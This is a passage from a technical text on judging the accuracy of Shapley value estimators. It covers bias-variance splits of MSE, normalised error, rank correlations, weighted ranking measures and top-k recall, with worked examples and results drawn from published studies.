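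Estimators that read the attribution off a surrogate can have this problem, because the surrogate may be unable to represent the value function exactly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* tests boosted-tree surrogates with and without Regression MSR's sampling-based correction. At about 100 calls per feature, leaving out the correction raised the average MSE on all eight data sets, by factors of 1.4 to 12.

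An unbiased estimator can still have a large error, though. In the same experiments, the average MSE of an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP was between 3 and almost 700 times that of Leverage SHAP.

The evaluator runs the estimator several times on the same test example. The variance between the runs estimates the variance term, and the squared difference between their average and the reference estimates the squared bias. The second estimate is slightly too high, because an average of R runs still has 1/R of the variance of a single run, so the evaluator should subtract the measured variance divided by R. Without this correction, ten runs of the unbiased estimator at T = 800 would show an apparent squared bias of 0.000125. Any error in the reference also counts as bias, since it is the same in every run.

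### A study that reports both parts

In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report squared bias, variance and Spearman correlation. They study data from several hospitals or measuring stations, each of which records different features. Their value function is the negative of the model's average loss over a population, so an attribution describes the model as a whole rather than a single output. Accuracy is limited by the number of complete records rather than the number of model calls, but squared bias and variance mean the same thing in both settings.

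The simulations have ten features. One site has 300 complete records, and three others have 2,000 records each but lack two features, a different pair at each site. The proposed method, FUSHAP, starts from the estimate based on the 300 complete records. It learns how much each record moves that estimate, predicts this effect from the features available at each incomplete site, and uses the larger sites to cancel some of the noise. The table gives results over 100 repetitions, with errors summed over the ten features.

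| Simulated model | Estimate | MSE (summed) | Squared bias | Variance | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 300 complete records only | 0.175 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.98 |
| Linear | Gaps filled with averages | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| Linear | FUSHAP | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| Linear | Only features that all sites record | 2.492 | 2.491 | 0.001 | −0.75 |
| Non-polynomial | 300 complete records only | 0.061 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.95 |
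| Non-polynomial | Gaps filled with averages | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| Non-polynomial | FUSHAP | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.94 |

In the linear simulation, bias makes up half of the error in the estimate from 300 records, which Li and colleagues describe as having low bias. The features at the site that supplied these records follow a slightly different distribution from those in the target population. Reweighting the records to correct for this reduced the squared bias from 0.087 to 0.019.

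In the linear simulation, the estimate with the smallest variance is also by far the worst, because it drops the six features that are missing somewhere, and these are the six most important. An evaluator who only compared repeated runs with one another would have found it very stable and not detected the error.

Bias does not always change the order of the features. In the linear simulation, filling the gaps with averages gives more than twice FUSHAP's MSE but a slightly higher Spearman correlation. In the non-polynomial simulation, this method has the same MSE as using the 300 complete records but a clearly lower correlation.

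Separating bias from variance is most useful when two estimators have similar total error. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) on records of Alzheimer's patients with nine features. The summed MSE was 6.83 using 300 complete records and 6.23 when missing values were filled in. Variance made up 88% of the error with complete records, while bias made up 98% of the error with filled-in values. If variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of complete records, having four times as many would reduce the 6.83 to about 2.3. The extra records would barely reduce the 6.23 unless they also made the filled-in values more accurate.

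The 300 patients were a random sample, so the estimate should have been nearly unbiased, but its measured squared bias ranged from 0.61 to 1.83 across four models. Noise in the average of the 50 runs accounts for about 0.13 of that. The reference may explain some of the rest. Li and colleagues computed it from 300 sampled subsets, although nine features have only 512 subsets, and they measured the loss on the patients they had used to train the model. A model usually has a lower loss on its training data than on new patients, and this difference would look like bias in an estimate based on new patients.

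### Offset, shrinkage and wrong pattern

Another way to split the MSE needs only one run. It compares the estimate with the reference across the features of one input:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=(\hat m-m)^2+(\hat s-s)^2+2\hat s s(1-r)$$

Here m̂ and m are the means of the estimated and reference attributions, ŝ and s are their standard deviations (dividing by n), and r is the Pearson correlation between them. The first term measures how far the estimates are too high or too low on average (offset). The second measures the error in their spread, which can be too narrow (shrinkage) or too wide (often because of noise). The third measures how wrong the pattern across features is.

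In a constructed example, four features have reference values of 0.34, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.06, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Estimate | Values | Offset | Spread | Pattern | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 0.05 too high | 0.39, 0.27, 0.23, 0.11 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Distances from the mean halved | 0.27, 0.21, 0.19, 0.13 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Middle two values swapped | 0.34, 0.18, 0.22, 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

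The last estimate has the lowest MSE, although it is the only one that puts the features in the wrong order. The offset term is zero for estimators that force the values to add up to v(N) − v(∅), if the reference values add up to the same total.

Shrinkage can lower the MSE of an estimate that correlates poorly with the reference. For a given correlation r, the MSE is smallest when the estimate's standard deviation is r times the reference's standard deviation, s. With no offset, an estimate with r = 0.52 can therefore have an MSE as low as 0.73s², while one with r = 0.59 and a standard deviation of s has an MSE of 0.82s².

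This could help to explain a result in *DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025). They divided film reviews among ten data owners and estimated how much each owner's data contributed to a classifier's accuracy. Instead of retraining the classifier for every group of owners, they predicted the accuracy for some groups. Predictions from a simple neural network gave Shapley values with an MSE of 0.0001 and a Pearson correlation of 0.52, while their own method had an MSE of 0.00022 and a correlation of 0.59. Pham and colleagues write that their method always had the lower MSE, but these figures contradict that. It is also unclear which method has the lower MSE, because there were five runs with standard deviations of about 0.00015. Reporting ŝ/s next to the MSE would show whether the network's estimates were closer together.

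### One large error or many small ones

MSE does not show how the error is distributed over the features. Suppose an input has 20 features, the most important has a reference value of 0.25, and none of the others exceeds 0.1. An estimate that gives the top feature a value of 0.05, an error of 0.2, and is exact on the others has an MSE of 0.002. An estimate with an error of about 0.045 on every feature has the same MSE.

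The first estimate may rank the top feature far down the list, while the second always ranks it first because it gives that feature at least 0.205 and every other feature at most 0.145. Mean absolute error is even more misleading here, since it is 0.01 for the first estimate and 0.045 for the second. The largest absolute error reveals the problem, at 0.2 for the first and 0.045 for the second. It takes no extra model calls, so it is worth reporting alongside the MSE.

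### Comparing errors across tasks

Because raw MSE changes with the scale of the output, its average over several tasks can depend almost entirely on the task with the largest outputs.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives an extreme example of this. Each entry in the table is the MSE averaged over 30 predictions, with about 100 model calls per feature.

| Data set (features) | Permutation sampling | Trees, uncorrected | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
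|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | 0.00062 | 0.00036 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Estate (15) | 0.0053 | 0.000033 | 0.000013 | 0.00000051 |
| ViT16 (16) | 0.00012 | 0.000046 | 0.000010 | 0.000013 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.00011 | 0.00042 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| IL60 (60) | 0.00013 | 0.000049 | 0.0000097 | 0.0000016 |
| CG60 (60) | 0.00014 | 0.00029 | 0.000076 | 0.0000062 |
| NHANES (79) | 0.0035 | 0.00070 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
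| Crime (101) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP's MSE is about 250,000 times as high on the crime data as on the real-estate data. If its MSE were simply averaged over the eight data sets, the crime data would account for 99.9% of the total. The uncorrected trees have a lower MSE than permutation sampling on five of the eight data sets, but their average MSE is almost twice that of permutation sampling because they do worse on the crime data.

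Normalising the error removes most of the difference in scale between data sets. Leverage SHAP's raw MSE in these experiments varies 30,000-fold across the last four data sets in the table. Musco and Witter report its normalised error on versions of the same four, at 10 calls per feature, and the highest value is about five times the lowest.

The number of features also affects the scale of the values, since each feature usually gets a smaller share when there are more of them. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) analyses I data sets that contribute to one model, in a setting where the values shrink like log(I)/I and the error of certain estimators shrinks like 1/I. At these rates, going from 100 data sets to 10,000 would reduce the MSE by a factor of 10,000 but the normalised error by only a factor of four, because most of the reduction in MSE would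 come from the values getting smaller.

Scale can also vary between inputs to the same model. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains a network to predict attributions, using noisy estimates as training targets. It warns that such a network can appear accurate by predicting the large attributions well and the rest as roughly zero, which puts the features in the wrong order for most inputs. Dividing each noisy target by its own size did not fully solve this, because the divisor was also noisy, which biased the targets. For scoring, the divisor should come from the reference, which also makes it the same for every estimator.

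Even normalised errors can differ by orders of magnitude between problems. Rundel and colleagues therefore combine them with a geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, and also report each estimator's average rank. In the table above, the uncorrected trees have a geometric mean less than half that of permutation sampling, although their plain average is higher. Much of this advantage comes from the real-estate data, where the trees' error is 160 times lower. Without that data set, their geometric mean is only about 18% lower.

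A nearly exact result can distort a geometric mean in the same way. One of Musco and Witter's data sets has so few features that 10 calls per feature cover every subset, so the median error of Leverage SHAP is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is only rounding error. Such a data set belongs in a separate row.

Average ranks avoid these distortions but ignore the size of the differences. OddSHAP has the best average rank of the eleven estimators tested, 1.50, against 2.62 for Regression MSR. It came second on each of the four data sets with up to 30 features and first on the four with more features. On the two small neural-network tasks, DistilBERT and ViT16, OddSHAP's error was 1.5 and 1.3 times that of Regression MSR, but on the crime data it was less than a quarter of Regression MSR's. Each of these differences counts as one place in the ranking. Some estimators ran on only four data sets, so their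 average ranks are not directly comparable with those of the others.

### Trivial baselines

Every report should include two estimates that require almost no work. The first gives every feature a value of zero and always has a normalised error of 1. An estimator that scores above 1 is further from the reference than this all-zero estimate.

The second baseline uses two model calls and divides the total equally, giving each feature (v(N) − v(∅))/n. Its normalised error is s²/(s² + m²), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reference Shapley values. In the constructed example with four features, this error is 0.2, so a paper could report a normalised error of 0.2 for an estimator that gives no information about the differences between features. In the example with twelve passages, two of which share all the credit, the error is 0.83.

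The equal split is also a natural starting point for regression estimators. Leverage SHAP computes its estimate as an equal split plus a correction that sums to zero over the features. Dividing an estimator's MSE by that of the equal split shows how much the correction reduces the error.

These baselines make published numbers easier to judge. In the linear simulation of Li and colleagues, the exact attributions should equal the model's squared coefficients, which run from 1 down to 0.01. The summed error would then be 2.53 for an estimate of all zeros and 1.05 for an equal split. The estimate that used only the shared features had an error of 2.49, barely better than all zeros and far worse than an equal split. FUSHAP's error was 0.052, about 2% of the all-zero error.

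*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* already reports normalised errors. With a quarter as many calls as there are classes of subsets, the mean normalised error was 0.35 for Regression MSR and 0.15 for Leverage SHAP. With as many calls as classes, the errors were 0.0048 for Regression MSR and 0.0062 for Leverage SHAP. An error of 0.35 is lower than the error from setting every value to zero, but giving every feature an equal share might have done better if the values were fairly similar.

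### When the reference is close to zero

Normalised error becomes unstable when all the reference values are small. Suppose the squared errors sum to 0.001 on each of two test examples, while the squared reference values sum to 0.1 on the first and 0.0001 on the second. The normalised errors are 0.01 and 10. Their mean is about 5, although the estimator was equally accurate in absolute terms on both examples. The normalised error is undefined if all the reference values are exactly zero, as they are for leave-one-out values when two passages both state the answer.

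Reference values can be small because the language model can answer the question without the passages, or because the effects of different feature combinations cancel in the Shapley average. The second case is harder to estimate because the model's output still varies a great deal between subsets.

Musco and Witter's accuracy guarantee bounds the normalised error by ε · γ, where ε gets smaller with more calls and γ depends on the input. γ is the part of the variation in output that no sum of attributions can reproduce, divided by the part that differences between the attributions explain. In their experiments, all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as γ increased. They also note that guaranteeing a small relative error for every value function is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently. A high normalised error on one input is therefore weak evidence against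 an estimator unless its competitors did much better on the same input.

One remedy is to divide the total squared error over all test examples of a task by the total of their squared reference values. In the example with two inputs, this gives 0.02. However, inputs with large attributions then count the most, as they do with raw MSE. Another remedy is to set a minimum size for the reference before looking at any estimates, then report the raw MSE for inputs below it and how many there were.

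## Measuring whether the features come in the right order

Someone who uses attributions to choose which passages to read first, or which words to cut from a prompt, needs the features in the right order but may not need their exact values. Rank correlation measures how closely an estimate's order matches the reference's. Offset and shrinkage do not affect it, because neither changes the order.

### Spearman, Kendall and Pearson correlation

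The two common rank correlations are Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. For n features without ties, they are

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here dᵢ is the difference between feature i's rank in the estimate and its rank in the reference. C is the number of feature pairs that have the same order in both lists, and D is the number that have opposite orders. Both correlations run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical order, and average 0 for a random order. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the values themselves.

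In a constructed example with five features, two estimates contain the same five values but give them to different features.

| Feature | Reference | Estimate A (rank) | Estimate B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 (1) | 0.12 (3) |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 (4) | 0.40 (1) |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.22 (2) | 0.22 (2) |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 (3) | 0.10 (4) |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 (5) | 0.06 (5) |

In estimate A, feature 2 is two places too low, and features 3 and 4 are each one place too high. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Two of the ten pairs are in the wrong order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Estimate B has the same pattern of mistakes one place higher in the ranking, so the most important feature drops to third. Its ρ and τ are also 0.7 and 0.6.

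The Pearson correlation is 0.91 for A and 0.06 for B. Feature 1 accounts for 72% of the variation in the reference values, so the Pearson correlation depends mostly on that feature. This can be an advantage when the sizes matter, as when Pham and colleagues use Pearson correlation to check how much credit each data owner gets. But an estimate that gets one dominant feature right can have a high Pearson correlation even if the other features are in random order.

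Kendall correlation is easier to interpret than Spearman correlation, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, or 80% in this example. It is also usually closer to zero. For normally distributed values with a Pearson correlation of 0.9, Spearman correlation is about 0.89 and Kendall correlation about 0.71. A Kendall figure from one paper is therefore not comparable with a Spearman figure from another.

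Within a single study, the choice between Kendall and Spearman correlation often matters little. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares rankings of training data under different measures of model performance. It uses both correlations and finds low values for the same comparisons.

### Signs, ties and exact zeros

Features can be ranked by signed value or by absolute value. A feature with an attribution of −0.30, which lowers the output, comes near the bottom of a signed ranking but may come near the top of an absolute one. Signed ranking is better for finding the passages that support an answer, and absolute ranking is better for finding the passages that affect it in either direction.

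Ranking features by absolute value ignores errors in sign. If the reference attributions are 0.30, −0.20 and 0.10, and the estimates have the same sizes with every sign reversed, the Spearman correlation is 1 for absolute values and −1 for signed values. An evaluator who ranks by absolute value should therefore also report how often the important features have the right sign.

Ties are common because sparse estimators, such as LASSO, set many attributions to exactly zero. The usual solution is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy and compute the Pearson correlation of these ranks, since the formula with dᵢ is no longer exact. Kendall correlation has a version for ties called τ-b:

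$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_{\text{est}})(P-T_{\text{ref}})}}$$

P is the total number of pairs, and the two T terms count the pairs tied in the estimate and in the reference.

How ties are handled can change the result considerably. In the linear simulation of Li and colleagues, the estimate based only on shared features gives zero to the six most important features and positive values to the other four. Giving the tied features their average rank produces the reported Spearman correlation of −0.75, if the other four are in the right order. Breaking the ties by column number would instead give −0.45 or −0.88, depending on whether the lower or the higher number came first.

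Breaking ties by column order is particularly bad in simulations, because they often list the features from most to least important. An estimate of all zeros could then get a perfect score. If tied features get their average rank instead, the correlation for that estimate is undefined, because all its ranks are equal. This probably explains why Li and colleagues give no correlation for the same method in their non-polynomial simulation, where the four features it keeps have no effect on the output. Leaving undefined results out of an average would favor an estimator by ignoring the cases where it failed to distinguish any features. Counting them as 0, the expected score of a random order, avoids this.

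### When most features are close to zero

The main weakness of Spearman and Kendall correlation is that they treat all rank positions equally. In a long prompt or an image, most features may have attributions close to zero, and their order matters little. Their order in the reference may also be mostly noise, which limits the correlation that even an exact estimate can reach.

Suppose m neighbouring features in the ranking come out in random order among themselves, and the other features have exactly the right ranks. The squared rank differences add up to m(m² − 1)/6 on average, and half of the pairs within the block are in the wrong order. The expected correlations are therefore

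$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=1-\frac{m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\tau]=1-\frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Two hypothetical estimates rank the 100 features of an input, ten of which are important. The first ranks the ten important features perfectly and the other 90 at random. Its expected Spearman correlation is only 0.27, and its expected Kendall correlation is 0.19. The second ranks the ten important features at random among themselves and the other 90 perfectly. Its expected correlations are 0.999 and 0.99, although it puts the right feature first only one time in ten. Most users would be much better off with the first estimate.

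Ranking by signed value does not help, because it moves the block of features near zero to the middle of the list without changing its size, and the formulas depend only on that size.

If the 90 unimportant features have reference values of exactly zero and share an average rank, the first estimate's Spearman correlation rises to the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. In the non-polynomial simulation of Li and colleagues, four of the ten features have no effect, so by the same calculation an estimate that gives these four slightly different values can score at most 0.97. Even the estimate that used all the data hidden from the other methods scored 0.96, so FUSHAP's 0.94 is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

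Exact zeros may also have affected the DASP experiments of 2019. Ancona and colleagues plotted root mean squared error and Spearman correlation against the number of network evaluations for medical data, DNA sequences and images of digits. On the DNA sequences, Kernel SHAP needed far more evaluations than DASP to reach the same rank correlation. On the images of digits, Kernel SHAP did worse than plain sampling. Ancona and colleagues suspected that its linear regression was poorly suited to complex models.

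Another possible reason is the background of the images. The experiment removed a pixel by setting it to zero, so if black pixels were already zero, removing one would change nothing. Plain sampling and DASP would then give that pixel an attribution of exactly zero, whereas Kernel SHAP's regression would usually give it a small nonzero value. If 600 of the 784 pixels were black, Kernel SHAP's Spearman correlation could not exceed about 0.74, even if it ranked the other 184 perfectly. However, this would not explain a higher root mean squared error.

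Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) may have run into the same weakness in *PolySHAP*. PolySHAP adds terms for pairs or larger groups of features to Kernel SHAP's regression, then divides each term equally among its features to get the Shapley values. They tested it on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features, at budgets from n + 1 calls up to 20,000, or up to all subsets for small inputs. On problems with 60 or more features, the competing methods had clearly higher Spearman correlations, although PolySHAP was very good at finding the five most important features. Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture that features with small attributions are mainly responsible for PolySHAP's lower correlations.

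Their MSE results suggest how this could happen. On a health survey with 79 features, they used 3,174 calls to fit the version with every pair, which has 3,160 coefficients. With ordinary sampling, its MSE was 0.24, compared with 0.005 for a version with half of the pairs and 0.012 for Kernel SHAP. Fitting almost as many coefficients as there are observations makes the estimates noisier, and noise usually disturbs the order of small, closely spaced values first. Recomputing the Spearman correlation without the small features would test the conjecture.

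Part of the problem went away when Fumagalli and colleagues evaluated every subset together with its complement. PolySHAP and Regression MSR then had some of the highest Spearman correlations. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that, with this paired sampling, Kernel SHAP returns the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with all pairs of features, provided there are enough calls to fit both. An evaluator can use this result to check the software, because the two methods should then get identical scores on every measure.

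### Restricting the ranking to features above the noise

The simplest remedy is to compute the correlation only for features whose reference values clearly exceed the noise in the reference, for example those more than two standard errors from zero. In the constructed case with 100 features, ranking only the ten important ones gives the first estimate a Spearman correlation of 1 and the second an expected correlation of 0.

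This approach can miss false alarms. If an estimate gave its highest value to a feature with no effect, the restricted correlation could still be 1, because the evaluator would have excluded that feature. Reporting the highest rank that the estimate gives to any excluded feature would reveal the error. The correlation is also coarse when few features remain. With four features, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.8. The evaluator should set the threshold from the reference alone, before looking at any estimates.

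### Giving the top ranks more weight

Other measures keep all the features but give more weight to the top of the list. Weighted Kendall correlation gives each pair of features a weight based on their ranks. It subtracts the total weight of the pairs in the wrong order from that of the pairs in the right order, then divides by the total weight of all pairs. For example, a feature at rank r can have a weight of 1/r, and a pair's weight can be the sum or the product of its two features' weights.

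Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines, also uses the sizes of the reference values:

$$\mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\phi_{e(j)}|/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\phi_{r(j)}|/\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here e(j) is the feature in position j of the estimate's ranking, and r(j) is the feature in position j of the reference's. Both rankings order features by the absolute value of their attributions. Swapping two features with nearly equal reference values hardly changes the score.

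Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced rank-biased overlap in 2010 for comparing ranked lists that may differ in length. It is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{k-1}A_k$$

where A_k is the number of features that the top k of both lists have in common, divided by k. For two complete rankings of the same features, A_k is 1 from k = n onwards. The evaluator chooses p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p concentrates the weight nearer the top.

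The next table gives the scores for the constructed examples. For the inputs with 100 features, the scores are expected values, and nDCG is calculated by assuming that the ten important attributions are evenly spaced from 1.0 down to 0.1 and the others are practically zero.

| Measure | Estimate A | Estimate B | Top 10 exact, other 90 random | Top 10 random, other 90 exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
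| Spearman | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Weighted Kendall, weights added | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Weighted Kendall, weights multiplied | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| nDCG | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| RBO, p = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

All the weighted measures give estimate A a higher score than B. But weighted Kendall correlation still gives the wrong answer for the inputs with 100 features if the weights of the two features in each pair are added, because the 90 unimportant features form so many pairs that their combined weight remains large. Multiplying the weights fixes this, but two evaluators could then reach opposite conclusions from the same estimates by choosing different weights.

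Bad rankings can get high nDCG scores. In the example with five features, a random order scores 0.77 on average and a completely reversed order scores 0.61, so B's 0.79 is hardly better than chance. Every nDCG result should appear next to the expected score for a random order, which takes no model calls to compute. This expected score is the mean absolute reference value times the sum of the discounts 1/log₂(j + 1), divided by the denominator of nDCG.

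RBO ignores the sizes of the attributions, and its scores depend on p. Estimates A and B score 0.83 and 0.38 with p = 0.5, but 0.93 and 0.86 with p = 0.9. An evaluator therefore has to choose p in advance, based on how far down the list users are likely to look.

### Results from studies that used weighted measures

*Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger, 2021) reports MSE, Spearman correlation and nDCG. Its method, SVEHNN, passes means and variances through a network much as DASP does. It explains a diagnosis based on the shape of part of the brain and a patient's clinical measurements. Exact Shapley values could not feasibly be computed for the patients, so the paper measures the estimates' accuracy on 100 artificial shapes of 16 points each, which a network had to classify as the letter X or I.

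| Method | Network evaluations | MSE | Spearman | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| Sampling | 512 | 0.0340 | 0.544 | 0.948 |
| SVEHNN | 512 | 0.0443 | 0.692 | 0.964 |
| Leave-one-out | 17 | 16.13 | 0.318 | 0.866 |

At 512 evaluations, sampling had a 23% lower MSE, but SVEHNN was better on both ranking measures. SVEHNN's shortfall from a perfect nDCG was about 31% smaller than sampling's, although the difference in nDCG looks small next to the difference in Spearman correlation. With 32,000 evaluations, sampling had an almost perfect nDCG but a Spearman correlation of only 0.95. The remaining ranking errors were therefore mostly among features with small or similar attributions.

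The comparison may favour SVEHNN, which needs two passes for each combination of 16 features and 16 subset sizes. That is 512 evaluations if each pass counts once. If each pass counts twice, as in the DASP experiments, SVEHNN used 1,024, and sampling would probably have ranked the features better with that many.

In *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Strobl and Lasko (2022) adapted RBO to compare rankings of the likely root causes of a patient's disease. Instead of choosing p, they weight the overlap at each depth by the reference Shapley value at that depth, as a share of the total. In the example with five features, this gives 0.85 for estimate A and 0.40 for B. However, when one feature has nearly all the credit, the score depends almost entirely on whether that feature comes first. RBO and MSE led to similar conclusions in their experiments. On diabetes data,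 their method's RBO was 10.7 percentage points higher than its nearest competitor's, and it reduced the MSE by 57.8%. But the errors in these experiments came mainly from limited data and hidden variables, not from a limited number of model calls.

A stricter measure counts only exact positions. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection*, used it to test SHEAR, an estimator that considers only the few other features that interact most strongly with the one it is estimating. Their ranking accuracy is

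$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e(j)=r(j)]/j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/j}$$

where the indicator in the numerator is 1 if the same feature is in position j of both rankings and 0 otherwise. Estimates A and B score 0.53 and 0.20, and a random order scores 1/n on average. One misplaced feature can ruin the score. With 13 features, as in their census data, moving the last feature to the top and leaving the others in order puts every feature in the wrong position. ACC falls to 0, while the Spearman correlation is still 0.57.

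Wang and colleagues rank by signed value, so the feature that most lowers the output usually comes last and gets the least weight. In the census data, the last position has 2.4% of the total weight and the first has 31%. Ranking by absolute value would avoid this.

At equal numbers of model evaluations, SHEAR had the lowest absolute error and the highest ACC of six methods on all three data sets. The methods ranked in the same order on two measures that do not use the exact Shapley values. One of these, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, is the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the leave-one-out values. It is a less reliable check on a Shapley estimator, because even exact Shapley values can correlate poorly with leave-one-out values when several features supply the same information.

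## Measuring whether the most important features are found

Some users only need a short list of features. A US lender that rejects a loan application must explain why, and Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) note in *SHAP@k* that lenders usually do this by listing the few factors that counted most against the applicant. The order of the remaining factors doesn't matter, and the order within the list may not either. If it doesn't, the evaluator only has to compare the set of k features with the highest estimates to the set of k features with the highest reference values.

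### Four ways to score a set

Write K̂ for the estimate's set and K for the reference's. Recall and precision are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\hat K\cap K|}{|K|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|\hat K\cap K|}{|\hat K|}$$

Precision and recall are equal if the estimated and reference sets both have k features, which is why some papers call this score precision and others recall. They differ if an estimator returns fewer than k features. For example, if k is 5 and LASSO gives only three features a nonzero attribution, all among the reference's top five, precision is 1 but recall is 0.6. They can also differ if a threshold defines the reference set. If eight features exceed the threshold and the estimate's top five are all among them, precision is again 1, but recall is 0.63, the highest possible when only five features are selected.

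The all-or-nothing score is 1 if the whole set is right and 0 otherwise. Its average over many runs estimates the probability that an estimator makes no mistake, but the score is 0 whether one feature is wrong or five are.

The inclusion-exclusion error measures how serious the worst mistake is. In the form that Kolpaczki and colleagues use, it is equivalent to

$$\rho=\max\left\{\phi_{(k)}-\min_{i\in\hat K}\phi_i,\;\; \max_{j\notin\hat K}\phi_j-\phi_{(k)}\right\}$$

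where φ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest reference value. The first term is how far the least important chosen feature falls below this boundary, and the second is how far the most important omitted feature lies above it. The error is never more than twice the estimate's largest absolute error.

The share of total absolute attribution that the chosen features capture is a useful addition to these scores. It is the sum of |φᵢ| over those features divided by the sum over all features, where φᵢ is the reference value in both sums.

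In a constructed example, eight features have reference values of 0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and k is 3.

| Features chosen | Recall | All-or-nothing | Inclusion-exclusion error | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 1, 2, 8 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

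Recall is the same for the three middle sets, although choosing feature 4 instead of feature 3 is harmless and leaving out feature 1 is not. The inclusion-exclusion error reflects this difference but depends only on the worst mistake, so it is lower for the last set than for the two above it, even though the last set has two wrong features. The share captured counts every chosen feature and is equal for the last three sets.

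Recall and the share captured are a good pair to report in most cases. The inclusion-exclusion error is worth adding when a single bad mistake would do harm, such as when a lender leaves out the main reason for rejecting a loan. Like raw MSE, this error depends on the scale of the model's output, so the evaluator should not average it over tasks with different scales.

### Correcting for chance

A random choice of k features out of n has an expected recall of k/n. With k = 5 and n = 14, this is 0.36, so a recall of 0.4 would be hardly better than guessing. The rescaled score

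$$\frac{\text{recall}-k/n}{1-k/n}$$

is 0 for a random choice on average and 1 for a perfect one. A recall of 0.6 becomes 0.38 with 14 features and 0.58 with 101. The last set in the table scores −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

The share captured also has a chance level of k/n, because k randomly chosen features hold that fraction of the total attribution on average. The all-or-nothing score needs almost no correction for chance, since five features chosen at random from 14 have only a 1 in 2,002 chance of all being right.

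### Which features count as most important

As with rank correlation, the evaluator has to choose between signed and absolute values. A lender needs signed values, with positive meaning "towards rejection". But if only three features raise the output, a signed top-five list must include two that have no effect or lower it. The evaluator can avoid this by limiting the list length k to the number of features whose reference values are clearly positive.

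Absolute values are better for deciding which parts of an input a model can do without, but noise makes absolute estimates too high on average. If a feature has an exact value of 0 and its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average absolute estimate is 0.04. A noisy feature with no effect can therefore rank above one with a small but real effect. Kolpaczki and colleagues designed their estimators for signed values and left absolute values to future work.

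The evaluator also has to choose k. The simplest way is to fix it in advance, ideally at the number of features users will see. In their paper on *shapiq*, a software package for Shapley values and interactions, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) tested estimators on 100 benchmark problems and reported precision at 5 alongside MSE. A fixed k makes the results easy to describe, but the precision expected by chance still depends on the number of features. For k = 5, it is 0.5 with ten features and about 0.05 with 101.

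If the intended use does not determine k, the evaluator should try several values. Kolpaczki and colleagues varied k at a fixed budget when testing Greedy CMCS, an estimator that concentrates on features near the boundary. For explanations of single predictions, it often had the lowest inclusion-exclusion error for k close to half the number of features, but only matched Kernel SHAP for smaller k.

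Another approach is to end the list where the reference values drop sharply. In the constructed example, the third, fourth and fifth features have reference values of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.08, so the list would end after the fourth. The number of samples needed to tell two features apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their values. If the samples are equally noisy, separating the fourth feature from the fifth therefore takes about 1/49 as many as separating the third from the fourth.

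Ending the list at a gap avoids arbitrary distinctions but makes the task much easier, so the scores are not comparable with those for a fixed k. The evaluator should choose the gap before looking at any estimates. Because k will then differ between test examples, the chance level will differ too, so it is better to average the rescaled score.

### Ties and near-ties

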